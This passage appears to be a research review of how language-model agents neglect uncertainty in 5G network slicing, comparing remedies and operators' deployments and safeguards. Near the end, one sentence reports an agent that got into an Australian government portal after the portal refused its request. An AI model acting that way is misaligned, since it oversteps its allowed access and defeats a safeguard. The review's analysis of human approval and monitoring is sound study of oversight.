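A quiz prompt with a penalty for mistakes requires a model to find an answer, estimate the chance that the answer is right, and weigh that chance against the penalty, all at once. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave each step its own prompt and passed the result of one to the next.

The researchers had found that models could decide well whether to answer or refuse only when that decision was the whole task. In one test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model should always have refused. The models refused 6% to 42% of the time when the test used graduate-level science questions. When the researchers replaced the questions with a plain gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

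The main experiment used six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows their average scores. A model would score 1 by answering everything correctly and 0 by refusing everything.

| Questions | Points for right and wrong answers | Scoring rule not mentioned | Rule in a single prompt | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | +1, −8 | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
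| General knowledge | +1, −8 | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| Graduate science | +1, −8 | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| Graduate science | +8, −1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Giving each of the three steps its own prompt helped a lot when mistakes had serious consequences. A single prompt that listed the same steps in order did not consistently help, so the models seem to have needed separate calls. The models also calculated expected values far more often when the decision had its own call.

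But even with separate prompts, the models would have scored higher on the medical and science questions by refusing them all. GPT-4o's science results suggest that the cause is overconfidence, which splitting the task doesn't correct. The model scored −0.05 when the penalty for a mistake was 8 points and −1.12 when it was only 4. The smaller penalty lowers the confidence needed to answer from 89% to 80%. If GPT-4o usually states a confidence between those two figures, it will refuse most questions at the higher penalty and answer most at the lower one, although it gets only about 52% right.

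The models' final scores were higher in 10 of 12 comparisons when the confidence prompt received only the letter of the chosen answer, without the reasoning behind it. This fits the suspicion of Kaddour and colleagues that plausible work distracts a model from the reasons it may be wrong.

When mistakes carried only a small penalty, separate prompts lowered the scores slightly because the models refused questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in such cases, but an operator can do this only after working out that the stakes are low.

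The split also helped reasoning models. On the science questions with a penalty of 8, it raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. Later results on the final step, acting on the probability, are mixed. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 reliably acts on a given probability if it can reason first, while Moon's small open models mostly ignored the threshold even when given the probability. A small, fast network model may therefore fail at this step even when the step has its own prompt. Ordinary code can compare the probability with the threshold instead, as in Wang and colleagues' external rule. The crane agent's digital twin already supplies the probability of a late command, so this comparison is nearly all that remains to be done.

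### A tool that reports uncertainty

A designer can also leave the decision to the model and give it better information. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested this with five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models searched for the best proteins, materials and reaction conditions in seven sets of laboratory data. In one task, they could test five of 1,728 combinations in each of ten rounds.

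A good search tests promising options and some poorly understood ones. Some of the agents had a tool that fitted a statistical model to the results so far. The tool could rank untested options by their predicted value plus a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty.

Without the tool, the reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning but kept choosing options close to those they had already tested. On two of three measures, a model's stated intent to explore did not correlate with how much it explored. Adding an instruction to consider uncertainty made no difference. With the tool, the agents' choices moved about halfway towards those made by statistical methods that seek out uncertain options.

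However, their results didn't reliably improve. No version of the agents clearly beat the average of several purely statistical methods that used the same statistical models as the tool. An operator would probably have done about as well by running the tool without a language model.

One reason is that the agent makes the final choice and can overrule the tool. In a task with twelve possible ligands (molecules that bind to the catalyst), GPT-5.4 picked the best one in 48.5% of its selections when the researchers removed all the chemistry from the prompt. The figure fell to 22.3% when the prompt gave the ligands' properties without their names, and to 5.6% when it gave the names too. When the names were included, GPT-5.4 tended to pick a much better-known ligand, and it rarely picked the best one whether or not it had the tool.

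Akke and colleagues also removed the past results from the prompt, so that the agent could learn from them only through the tool. Its choices then accounted for uncertainty about as much as those of a standard statistical method. The effect on performance varied too much to measure with seven datasets.

For a network, this suggests giving the agent the CVaR and the share of late commands, but not the raw simulated runs. The comparison is limited because a laboratory agent looks for uncertainty to learn from it, while the crane agent has to guard against it. But in both cases, giving a model a measure of uncertainty doesn't ensure that its decision will reflect it.

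### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

In *Symbiotic agents*, Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025) use a language model to interpret goals and explain decisions, and a conventional algorithm to handle the numbers. Their test of two such agents on a working 5G testbed is the most direct network evidence outside the work of Chergui and colleagues.

One agent keeps a slice's data rate near a target by changing its share of the radio capacity. A simple controller makes each correction:

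new share = current share + K × (target rate − measured rate)

If K is too small, the controller takes many corrections to reach the target, and if K is too large, the rate overshoots. The right value changes with the signal, so the language model tracks how many corrections the controller needs and picks a new K when the average rises above two. The controller keeps running in the meantime, so a slow answer from the model doesn't delay it.

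The researchers replayed the signal conditions of 78 vehicle journeys, in which the network's total capacity sometimes fell from 120 megabits per second to 30. The slice had to stay within 5 megabits per second of a target of 20. The table gives the typical error as a root mean square, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| What sets the slice's share | Error (megabits per second) |
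|---|---|
| Controller, with K tuned by hand | 4.5 |
| Controller, with K from GPT-4o | 4.5 |
| Controller, with K from Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4 |
| Controller, with K from Llama 3.2 1B | 11.8 |
| Controller, with a badly chosen K | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 48.0 |

A three-billion-parameter model that answers in 82 milliseconds tuned the controller as well as an engineer did. The one-billion-parameter model barely improved on the bad setting. This is a reason for caution about running network agents on the smallest models, although they may be better suited to other jobs.

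A typical error of 4.4 is also close to the tolerance of 5. If the errors followed a normal distribution around zero, the rate would be outside the permitted range about a quarter of the time. The controller reduces the typical error but has no separate protection against rare, large ones.

The other agent negotiates a data rate on behalf of a customer. Before the bargaining starts, an optimiser looks for the rate that best balances what the customers want against the network's own target. It repeats the calculation 100 times with slightly different starting demands, then gives the agents a 95% confidence interval for the result. An agent has to offer a rate within the interval or explain why it didn't.

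This cut GPT-4o's average distance from the best rate from 9.0 megabits per second to 0.6, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 18.5 to 1.3. A well-tuned optimiser without any language model was off by 0.9, so the models added little accuracy. They instead turned requests in ordinary language into numbers and explained the outcome. The agents usually agreed within five rounds, which took 10 to 48 seconds.

The interval is a poor measure of risk because it describes how much the optimiser's answer varies between repeats, and it would be just as narrow on a link that might fail in the next minute. Its half-width is 1.96 × s/√100, where s is the standard deviation of the answers. If s is 5 megabits, the half-width is about 1 megabit, and with 10,000 repeats instead of 100 it would be about 0.1.

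A demonstration by Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein shows what this can lead to. Three customer agents agreed on 51 megabits per second while the signal was good. After 200 seconds the signal weakened, and the network could deliver at most 30, even at full capacity. The agents negotiated again and settled on 13. Their first agreement was precise but didn't allow for the signal weakening, and they corrected it only after the network had failed to deliver the agreed rate.

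Over the whole journey, the agents used 44% less radio capacity than a fixed target of 55 megabits. Part of that saving came from the slower service, and part from a period when the customers agreed to switch the radio off. An optimiser protects against uncertainty only if its goal accounts for that uncertainty, as the CVaR check of Chergui and colleagues does.

### Planning several steps ahead

The remedies so far evaluate one decision at a time. A split that is safe now can leave a slice short of bandwidth later, so an agent may need to compare sequences of actions and outcomes. Monte Carlo tree search, used in the game-playing system AlphaGo, does this by simulating many possible futures and recording how each action turns out.

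The standard version stores only the average result for each action. An action that always earns 5 has the same average as one that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the search can't distinguish them. The two algorithms in *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keep the whole distribution of results instead. One counts how many results fall near each point on a fixed grid, and the other stores the results themselves.

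To decide which action to simulate next, the search draws a random distribution that is plausible given the results so far and calculates a score:

score = CVaR of that distribution + B × N^(1/4) / √n

Here N is the number of times the search has reached this situation, n is the number of times it has tried this action, and B is a constant. The last term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. After 10,000 visits, the term is B for an action with 100 trials and 0.2 × B for one with 2,500. When the search ends, the agent takes the action with the best CVaR.

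Trinh and colleagues prove that the error in the plan's estimated value shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so quadrupling the simulations halves the bound on the error. Using a fixed grid adds some error. In their tests, storing distributions improved the worst results and reduced catastrophes in problems where the safest action was not the best on average.

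The guarantee depends on how CVaR is defined for a plan with several steps. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) compares three definitions. Whole-run CVaR adds up the costs of each possible future and averages the worst totals. Nested CVaR, which Trinh and colleagues use, works backwards from the last step and averages the worst outcomes again at every step. The paper's own method applies CVaR to the cost of each step, given what the agent knows at that moment, and then takes an ordinary average over what might happen later.

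Suppose a split has to last for two more steps. Each step independently has a 10% chance of a weak signal, which causes a loss of 10. The agent observes each step's signal by the time that step begins. At a confidence level of 0.90, the definitions give very different answers.

| How the agent measures the plan's cost | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 |
| CVaR at each step, averaged over the future | 2 |
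| Whole-run CVaR | 11 |
| Nested CVaR | 20 |

The per-step method gives the same figure as the plain average. The agent knows the signal once a step begins, so no uncertainty remains for CVaR to measure. The method accounts for the chance of a weak signal only when it averages over future steps. Its figure is therefore too low for the worst 10% of runs, where the true cost averages 11. Nested CVaR overestimates that cost here because it assumes both steps will go badly.

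Limiting the probability of failure at each step has a similar problem, since small chances of failure add up over a long run.

Pariente and Indelman designed their method for a different danger. A robot that doesn't know exactly where it is may already be next to a cliff, and the per-step CVaR makes it plan for that possibility. The method works with any planner that minimises average cost, because the designer only has to change how the planner calculates each step's cost.

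It also avoids a mathematical problem with nested CVaR. According to Pariente and Indelman, the error bounds for earlier nested methods grow by a factor of 1/(1 − α) at every step. At a confidence level α of 0.99999, that factor is 100,000, so the bound is useless after a few steps. The bound for their own method includes the factor only once.

Even so, their full guarantee applies only if the error in the simulated probabilities is smaller than the tail, which is 0.001% at this level. By the usual bound on sampling error, that would take about 18 billion independent simulated cases, and the crane agent has a hundred runs. Tail planning also shares the main weakness of CVaR bargaining, because a twin with the wrong traffic data will simulate futures incorrectly.

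### Adjusting the margin after each outcome

An agent can catch errors in its twin by comparing the twin's predictions with what happens. Conformal methods use observed errors to adjust how cautious a system is, without assuming a particular distribution. Most of them control an average, such as the share of wrong predictions. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to CVaR.

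Their method turns a single dial, λ, where lower settings are safer. In a network, the dial could be the longest predicted delay that an agent may accept. After each decision the method observes a loss, R, and updates the dial in two steps:

ℓ = c + max(0, R − c) / (1 − α)

new λ = λ − g × (ℓ − target)

The first line is the expression inside Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. The threshold c marks where the tail begins, and the method learns it as it runs. The constant g sets how far the dial moves.

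Suppose the confidence level α is 0.90, c is 0.2 and the target CVaR is 0.3. A small loss of 0.1 makes ℓ equal to 0.2, so the dial goes up by 0.1 × g. A loss of 0.5 makes ℓ equal to 3.2, so the dial goes down by 2.9 × g, enough to undo 29 of those increases.

Chen and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the losses that actually occur will exceed the target by at most a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of decisions. This guarantee holds even if conditions change or an opponent picks the losses. It is much stronger than any guarantee the confidence score in the negotiation paper can provide, since that score is calculated without comparing the twin with the network.

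But the proof holds only if losses stay within a known range, the agent observes the loss after every decision, and some setting of the dial brings the loss down to its minimum. A chatbot has such a setting because it can decline to show any reply, but a network agent may not, because refusing a new split leaves the old one in place. The guarantee would apply to a network agent only if the operator had a true fallback, such as stopping the crane safely.

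The constant also grows very quickly with the confidence level. With losses between 0 and 1 and a confidence level of 0.90, the main term of the bound falls to 0.01 after about 8.6 million decisions, which takes 99 days at one decision a second. At a confidence level of 0.99999, it would take about two quadrillion years at the same rate. These are worst-case figures, and the method can settle much sooner in practice, but the guarantee by itself is useless at the reliability that URLLC needs.

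The experiments used confidence levels from 0.75 to 0.90. In one, the method adjusted how strictly a filter blocked toxic replies from a small Llama model. It kept CVaR close to its target of 0.1 even when the researchers made toxic replies steadily more common. A fixed filter setting, chosen from the first thousand cases, blocked far more than necessary. A second toxicity classifier was used instead of human judges, so the test shows that the method can track a score but is weaker evidence about real harm.

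In the other experiment, the dial set how much of a portfolio went into American shares between 1991 and 2025. Measured over the whole period, CVaR was near its target, but it rose during the crashes. The method controls CVaR over the long run, so it can allow several failures close together, and it learns from losses only after they happen. That may be acceptable for video, but for a crane the operator would want the method to learn from harmless near misses, such as delays of 9 milliseconds, by counting them as small losses.

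### Training the model

Training could build caution into the model, which would save the time that extra calls and simulations take. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the average of its worst replies, rather than the average of all its replies. They vary the share of replies that counts as the worst and give the model that share as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining.

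They trained a 70-million-parameter model at shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at shares in between. The task shown here was to avoid harmful replies, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Average of the worst 20% of replies | Average of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Without this training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Without this training, with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
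| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate model trained for each share | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separate ones. It had about 1% more parameters than an ordinary model and took about 8% longer to train than a model with one fixed risk level. Stating the risk level in the prompt worked far less well than training, which agrees with the quiz results on stated penalties.

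But the model that learned only from its worst 10% of replies did almost as well at both shares, so being able to adjust caution added little in this task. It helped more in writing positive film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 on the worst 80% of replies, compared with 0.79 for the most cautious fixed model.

The larger problem for a network is that Liu and colleagues measure risk by how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary, so their training teaches the model to avoid an occasional terrible reply. The crane agent could propose the same split every time and still face late commands, because the radio signal varies. To teach it about that risk, the reward would have to depend on simulated delays. Also, the smallest tail in this training was 10%, equivalent to a confidence level of 0.90.

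Another kind of training targets overconfidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer along with its confidence, q, and reward it with

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that claims certainty earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A model that reports 60% earns 0.36, which is the most it can get with that answer. In general, the best possible reward for an answer with probability p is p², so the model gains by choosing the likeliest answer and by being honest about it. Damani and colleagues found that this made confidence more accurate without making the answers worse, including on unfamiliar types of question, while ordinary training on right and wrong answers made confidence less accurate.

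This would help with the remaining weakness of the separate prompts and the external rule, since both depend on the model's stated confidence. It wouldn't teach a model to act on that confidence when a mistake becomes more serious. The crane agent gets its probabilities from the twin, so better confidence estimates would mainly help it judge whether the twin suits the site.

### How the remedies compare

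No study has tested these remedies against one another on the same task. For a decision like the crane's, the evidence favours using code to compare any tail figure with a limit, because models still make mistakes when they do it themselves. Feedback from measured delays would then help correct the margin when the twin is wrong. The prompt and training methods are more useful when the doubt comes from the model's own knowledge, as when it diagnoses an unfamiliar fault.

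| Remedy | What it needs in advance | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | The value of right answers, mistakes and refusals | Nothing | Three model calls instead of one |
| Uncertainty tool | A statistical model and data to fit it | Nothing, since the agent can overrule it | Extra calls, and possibly worse choices than the tool's own |
| Optimiser with a language model | A formula for the goal | Nothing about rare outcomes unless the goal includes them | Engineering work, and 10 to 48 seconds for a negotiation |
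| Tail-based tree search | An accurate simulator and the cost of each outcome | A result close to the best nested CVaR, given enough simulations | Many simulations for every decision |
| Conformal control of CVaR | The range of losses, a safe fallback and feedback on every decision | Long-run CVaR close to the target, even if conditions change | Very slow guarantees at high confidence levels, and some real losses to learn from |
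| Risk-conditioned training | A way to score replies and a range of risk levels | Nothing about risks outside the model's own replies | Retraining, which needs access to the model |
| Rewards for accurate confidence | Practice questions with known answers | Honest confidence earns the most reward in training, with no promise for new tasks | Retraining, and a separate rule for acting on the confidence |

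## Would uncertainty neglect undermine agents in working networks?

Uncertainty neglect would rarely do serious damage in late 2026, mainly because few operators let a language model make important changes on its own. Most agents in use find faults and suggest repairs to engineers. The danger grows as operators move towards autonomous networks, and several of the planned safeguards rely on the same simulations that could mislead the agents.

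### What agents do in operators' networks

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is one of the most independent agents. It uses Google's Gemini models to look after the radio network in Germany. According to the company's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025), one of its agents searches online directories and social media for public events and estimates their size. A second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, and a third carries out changes, such as moving capacity or adjusting settings.

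RAN Guardian went live in November 2025 and triggered over 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month, according to Deutsche Telekom. Before the carnival events of February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites for problems. Only five reached peak load, and it adjusted those during the events.

Deutsche Telekom limits what its agents can do. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025) quotes its head of network strategy, Ahmed Hafez, as saying that people monitor the agents and can stop them at any point. The agents make most decisions themselves, but only from a finite list of actions that the company considers safe. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep human approval for critical changes as it automates more of the network.

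The Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO uses agents to advise its engineers. NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026) describes how the agents analyse data from more than a million devices, look for the cause of a fault and recommend a repair. The company says this has more than halved its response time for complex failures. O2 Telefónica's assistant in Germany also advises engineers, according to RCR Wireless News' *O2 Telefónica develops AI assistant for network operations* (2026).

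DOCOMO gives more autonomy to another system, Nokia's MantaRay AutoPilot. An engineer sets a quality target, and the software chooses the radio settings and applies them in cycles as short as 15 minutes. NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Becomes First in Japan to Deploy Nokia's AI-powered MantaRay AutoPilot* (2026) calls the system AI but doesn't mention a language model. Its example target, keeping quality in an area "above X Mbps", doesn't specify whether X applies to the average speed or to nearly every user's speed.

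Agents that design network slices are at an earlier stage. Telefónica Deutschland has completed a proof of concept with the software company Blue Planet, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*. The agents in the negotiation paper bargain over bandwidth in simulation, and none of these operators describes agents that do so in a live network.

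Most networks are still below level 4 on TM Forum's scale, the level at which a network makes decisions across several domains. Nvidia, a chipmaker that sells AI systems to operators, says in *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* that network automation is typically at level 2 or 3. In Nvidia's survey of 1,038 people in the industry, 88% of organisations reported being at levels 1 to 3, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence drives autonomous networks, customer service gains*. Only about a quarter of the respondents worked for operators, so the survey is a rough guide to working networks.

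Many operators want to go further. Huawei (2026) counts 18 that have announced level 4 strategies. Verizon also aims for level 4 and is installing Ericsson's network controller across the United States, along with programs that detect and explain faults, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026).

### Four conditions for harm

Uncertainty neglect is most dangerous when an agent

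- controls a resource with a hard limit, such as the bandwidth that keeps the crane's commands under 10 milliseconds
- decides from a point estimate, usually because its tools supply nothing else
- acts without an independent check
- acts faster than people can correct it.

Suppose the crane receives 100 commands a second and the agent chooses a bad split that makes 5% of them late. If an engineer takes ten minutes to notice and restore the old split, 3,000 commands arrive late. If a monitoring program restores it after one second, the same mistake makes only five commands late.

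| System | Controls a hard limit? | Acts without a check? | Too fast for people to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian | It controls radio capacity, but the company mentions no delay guarantee | Yes for most actions, within a fixed list | Partly, since it handles an event in about a minute |
| DOCOMO's maintenance agents | No, they only recommend | No, engineers decide | No |
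| DOCOMO's AutoPilot | Yes, if the quality target is a firm promise | Apparently yes | Partly, since people could step in between cycles |
| O2 Telefónica's assistant | No, it only recommends | No, engineers decide | No |

The table leaves out the second condition because the operators don't publish what information their agents receive. For example, RAN Guardian's first agent estimates the size of each event, but Deutsche Telekom doesn't say whether the next agent receives a range or a single number, which could hide a lot of uncertainty.

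RAN Guardian comes closest to meeting all four conditions among the systems that use language models, but the kind of work it does limits the harm from neglecting uncertainty. A hundred actions in a month is three or four a day, few enough for people to review each one afterwards. At the carnival, it also adjusted sites when they reached peak load, so a wrong crowd estimate mattered less. Waiting for peak load is acceptable if the crowd's videos just slow down for a minute, but the first sign of overload could also be a late command to a crane.

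The list of safe actions limits the harm each mistake can do, but it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Whether an action is safe can also depend on conditions. For example, moving capacity to a carnival parade is harmless when the neighbouring district is quiet, but not when a second crowd has gathered there.

AutoPilot could have the same problem even without a language model, unless the operator states how often the network must meet the target.

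Advisory agents rely on an engineer to catch their mistakes, which works only if the engineer knows how uncertain the diagnosis is. If an agent presents its best guess as the known cause of a fault, a hurried engineer may approve the wrong repair.

### Where the safeguards sit

The tutorial by Chergui and colleagues divides its safeguards between the two controllers of an open radio network. The slow, non-real-time controller sets which goals, limits and prompts the agents may use. It sends these as policies to the near-real-time controller, where small programs make bounded changes after a quick check against recent measurements. A separate management link carries logs back so engineers can compare each decision with its result.

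For the crane, the slow controller might require that 99.999% of commands arrive within 10 milliseconds and reserve at least 20 megahertz for the slice. A program in the fast controller could then change the slice's bandwidth by up to 2 megahertz at a time, but never reduce it below the reserve. A language model that misjudged the risk could still waste bandwidth, but it couldn't take the reserve away.

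The tutorial recommends testing a large change in a digital twin and then applying it to a small part of the system before it reaches the whole network. Some actions, such as restarting a function in the core network, may also need a person's approval.

The tutorial also gives the rule that an agent should check an automated recommendation if doing so reduces the expected loss by more than the check costs. The rule is sound, but it fails when the agent neglects its uncertainty.

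In the earlier example, the agent has 60% confidence in an alarm, and a restart gains 10 if the fault is real and loses 30 if it isn't. Suppose a perfect check reduces the payoff by 1. Without the check, a sound agent leaves the system alone and gets 0. With it, the agent restarts only when the fault is real and gains 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average, so it checks. An agent that treats the alarm as certain expects 10 without the check and 9 with it, so it skips the check and loses 6 on average. The operator should therefore make checks compulsory for certain actions, as the tutorial also recommends, rather than make them depend on the agent's confidence.

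### Why language models stay out of the fastest loops

In the usual O-RAN design, the near-real-time controller handles loops that take between 10 milliseconds and one second, and the slow controller handles longer ones. The base station makes faster decisions, such as which user transmits next.

The small model in the anchoring study by Chergui and colleagues takes an average of 0.95 seconds to answer, which is fast enough for the slow controller. The tutorial also calls such a model compatible with near-real-time work, but with an average so close to the one-second ceiling, many individual answers could exceed it. Judging the model by its average ignores this variation, as the crane agent did.

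A negotiation also takes more than one answer. If two agents each make five counter-proposals, they need about 9.5 seconds. The study's simulated network updates every 10 milliseconds, so it updates about 950 times in that period, and a burst of traffic can begin and end before the agents agree.

A language model can therefore set a margin for the next few minutes, but simpler code has to respond to a fading signal, as in the 5G test where a model tuned a conventional controller. The margin has to cover everything that might happen before the model's next answer, so slower models need larger margins.

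### What a wrong twin gets past

The tutorial's safeguards protect well against randomness that the twin simulates correctly. They protect less well against errors in the twin itself.

| Safeguard | What it handles | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limits in the slow controller | Choices that are unsafe under known conditions | Conditions that the engineers didn't foresee |
| Margins and thresholds in the fast controller | Ordinary changes in signal and traffic | Changes larger than the margin, and badly calibrated confidence |
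| Trial in a digital twin | Randomness that the twin includes | Anything the twin gets wrong |
| Staged rollout | Errors that appear at the test sites | Rare failures and unusual sites |
| Human approval | Dangers that an engineer knows about | Errors in figures that the engineer can't check |

At the mast beside the new stadium, for example, a split that is too tight for match days would pass tests in the outdated twin. An engineer who sees only the twin's results may then approve it.

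A staged rollout compares the plan with the real network, but if the operator tries it at ten randomly chosen sites out of 200, there is a 5% chance that the stadium is one of them. The trial would also have to include a match day. Rare failures are easy to miss too. If a policy fails once in 1,000 decisions, a trial of 100 independent decisions will show no failures 90% of the time.

Having agents check each other has a similar weakness. Deutsche Telekom's *DT MWC2026 Factsheet MINDR* (2026) describes a planned system in which several agents jointly assess each possible cause of a fault to reduce false positives. This could catch one agent's mistake, but not an error they all share.

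Measured delays would reveal the twin's error, but not before the first match day, so someone has to tell the system that the stadium has opened. RAN Guardian's search for public events provides some of this information.

### When agents are too cautious

An agent can also reserve far more than it needs. In the anchoring study, Chergui and colleagues argue that language-model agents waste energy by sticking to cautious opening proposals. They simulated 200 negotiations over 60 megahertz of bandwidth and 40 gigahertz of computing capacity, again between a video slice and an ultra-reliable one.

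The experiment compared a fixed way of opening the negotiation with a random one. According to the tutorial, energy savings never rose much above 12% with the fixed opening, while random openings gave a median saving of about 17.5% and a maximum of 25%. Both versions reportedly stayed within the promised delay limits.

The code set the model's opening proposal in both versions of the experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was cautious by nature. In the fixed version, the code calculated the smallest share that met the CVaR limit, with a buffer of about 5%, and prompted the model to propose roughly that amount. In the random version, it drew a random number and prompted the model to propose exactly that.

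The random openings were also lower on average than the fixed ones. If the video slice needs 20 megahertz without the buffer, the fixed opening is 21 megahertz, while the random one falls between 12 and 22 and is most often near 18. Some of the saving may come from starting lower, which a fixed opening of 18 megahertz would also do. The study doesn't compare the random openings with a fixed opening at that lower level, so it can't show how much the randomness itself contributes.

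It is also unclear whether the model stuck to its opening proposal. In the tutorial's version of the algorithm, the code checks the opening proposals before it prompts the model for another. If they fit the available bandwidth and both agents' scores pass a threshold, the code records an agreement at once. A safe opening proposal could therefore survive because the code accepted it before prompting the model again.

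The waste may also be smaller than it looks, because the video slice's 50-millisecond delay limit applies to CVaR at a confidence level of 0.95. Under the study's formula for exponential delays, that CVaR is four times the average. The tutorial says the fixed version held the slice's delay near 10 milliseconds, while the random version let it rise to as much as 25. If those figures are averages, the fixed version's CVaR was about 40 milliseconds.

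| Reported video delay | CVaR if the figure is already a CVaR | CVaR if the figure is an average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms, fixed opening | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| 25 ms, highest with random openings | 25 ms | 100 ms |

If the figures are averages, the fixed version used most of its allowance, and the random version sometimes exceeded it. This reading fits how the code set the fixed opening, since the smallest share that keeps CVaR within 50 milliseconds should give an average of about 12.5 milliseconds. But it conflicts with the report that both versions met their limits. Whether the fixed agents were too cautious depends on which figure the tutorial reports.

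### What excess caution costs

Even so, unnecessary caution wastes energy. If the anchoring study uses the same power figures as the negotiation paper, the whole system draws 43 watts at full use, and the gap between savings of 12% and 17.5% is about 2.4 watts. If that gap came entirely from bandwidth, it would equal 4.7 megahertz, enough to carry about 28 megabits per second for another slice.

A real mast uses far more power than this simulated one, so the percentages are more informative than the watts. According to RCR Wireless News, O2 Telefónica says it has cut electricity costs in its antenna network by around 10% by matching network resources to demand. An agent that kept everything running in case of a surge would lose much of that saving.

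Applying the strictest standard to every slice is especially wasteful. In a simple queue with exponential delays, the average delay in seconds is 1 divided by the spare capacity, which is the number of messages per second that the link could handle beyond those that arrive. To keep CVaR within a limit, the link needs

spare capacity = (1 − ln(1 − α)) / limit.

| Confidence level α | Spare capacity for a 50 ms limit | Spare capacity for a 10 ms limit |
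|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 messages per second | 400 messages per second |
| 0.99 | 112 | 561 |
| 0.999 | 158 | 791 |
| 0.99999 | 250 | 1,251 |

If an operator applied the crane's standard to a video slice that needs 50 milliseconds at 0.95, the slice would require nearly 16 times as much spare capacity. This capacity doesn't depend on how much traffic the slice carries, so the waste is largest relative to traffic on quiet slices.

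Too much caution can also cause the failures it should prevent. Suppose 60 megahertz are available, and the video slice needs 30 and the crane needs 25. If each agent adds 10%, they ask for 60.5 megahertz in total, and one has to give way even though both needs fit within the 60. In the anchoring study, when opening requests exceed the total, the agents have to make concessions, which can push a slice over its delay limit. The remedy is to keep one shared reserve, or to have the agents state their needs and margins separately so that the controller can identify which part is safe to cut.

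### No documented outage so far

None of these operators' announcements describes an outage or near miss caused by an agent's handling of uncertainty. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* discusses recent cases of agents taking unexpected actions, including one that got into an Australian government portal after the portal refused its request. It doesn't name any case of an agent bringing down a mobile network.

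This is weak evidence that the agents are safe. Operators seldom announce mistakes in press releases, and most of these systems have been live for a year or less. Even if all of RAN Guardian's first 100 or so actions went well, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

Operators may also lack the records to tell whether uncertainty neglect is affecting their agents. TM Forum (2026) reports that in a survey of 130 operators, 72% considered their AI trustworthy but only 14% could produce evidence for it. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV that logs aren't necessarily enough, because an operator must be able to reconstruct why an agent made a decision.

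For uncertainty neglect, that means recording the information the agent had as well as what it did. An engineer who reads "predicted delay 8.5 milliseconds, split accepted" in a log can't tell whether the twin supplied only an average or the agent ignored the slow runs. The first fault calls for a change to the twin's output, and the second for a different model or a fixed rule. Telstra and Ericsson have started a working group that could help. According to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (2026), one of its concerns is how much confidence a network can place in the knowledge behind each decision.
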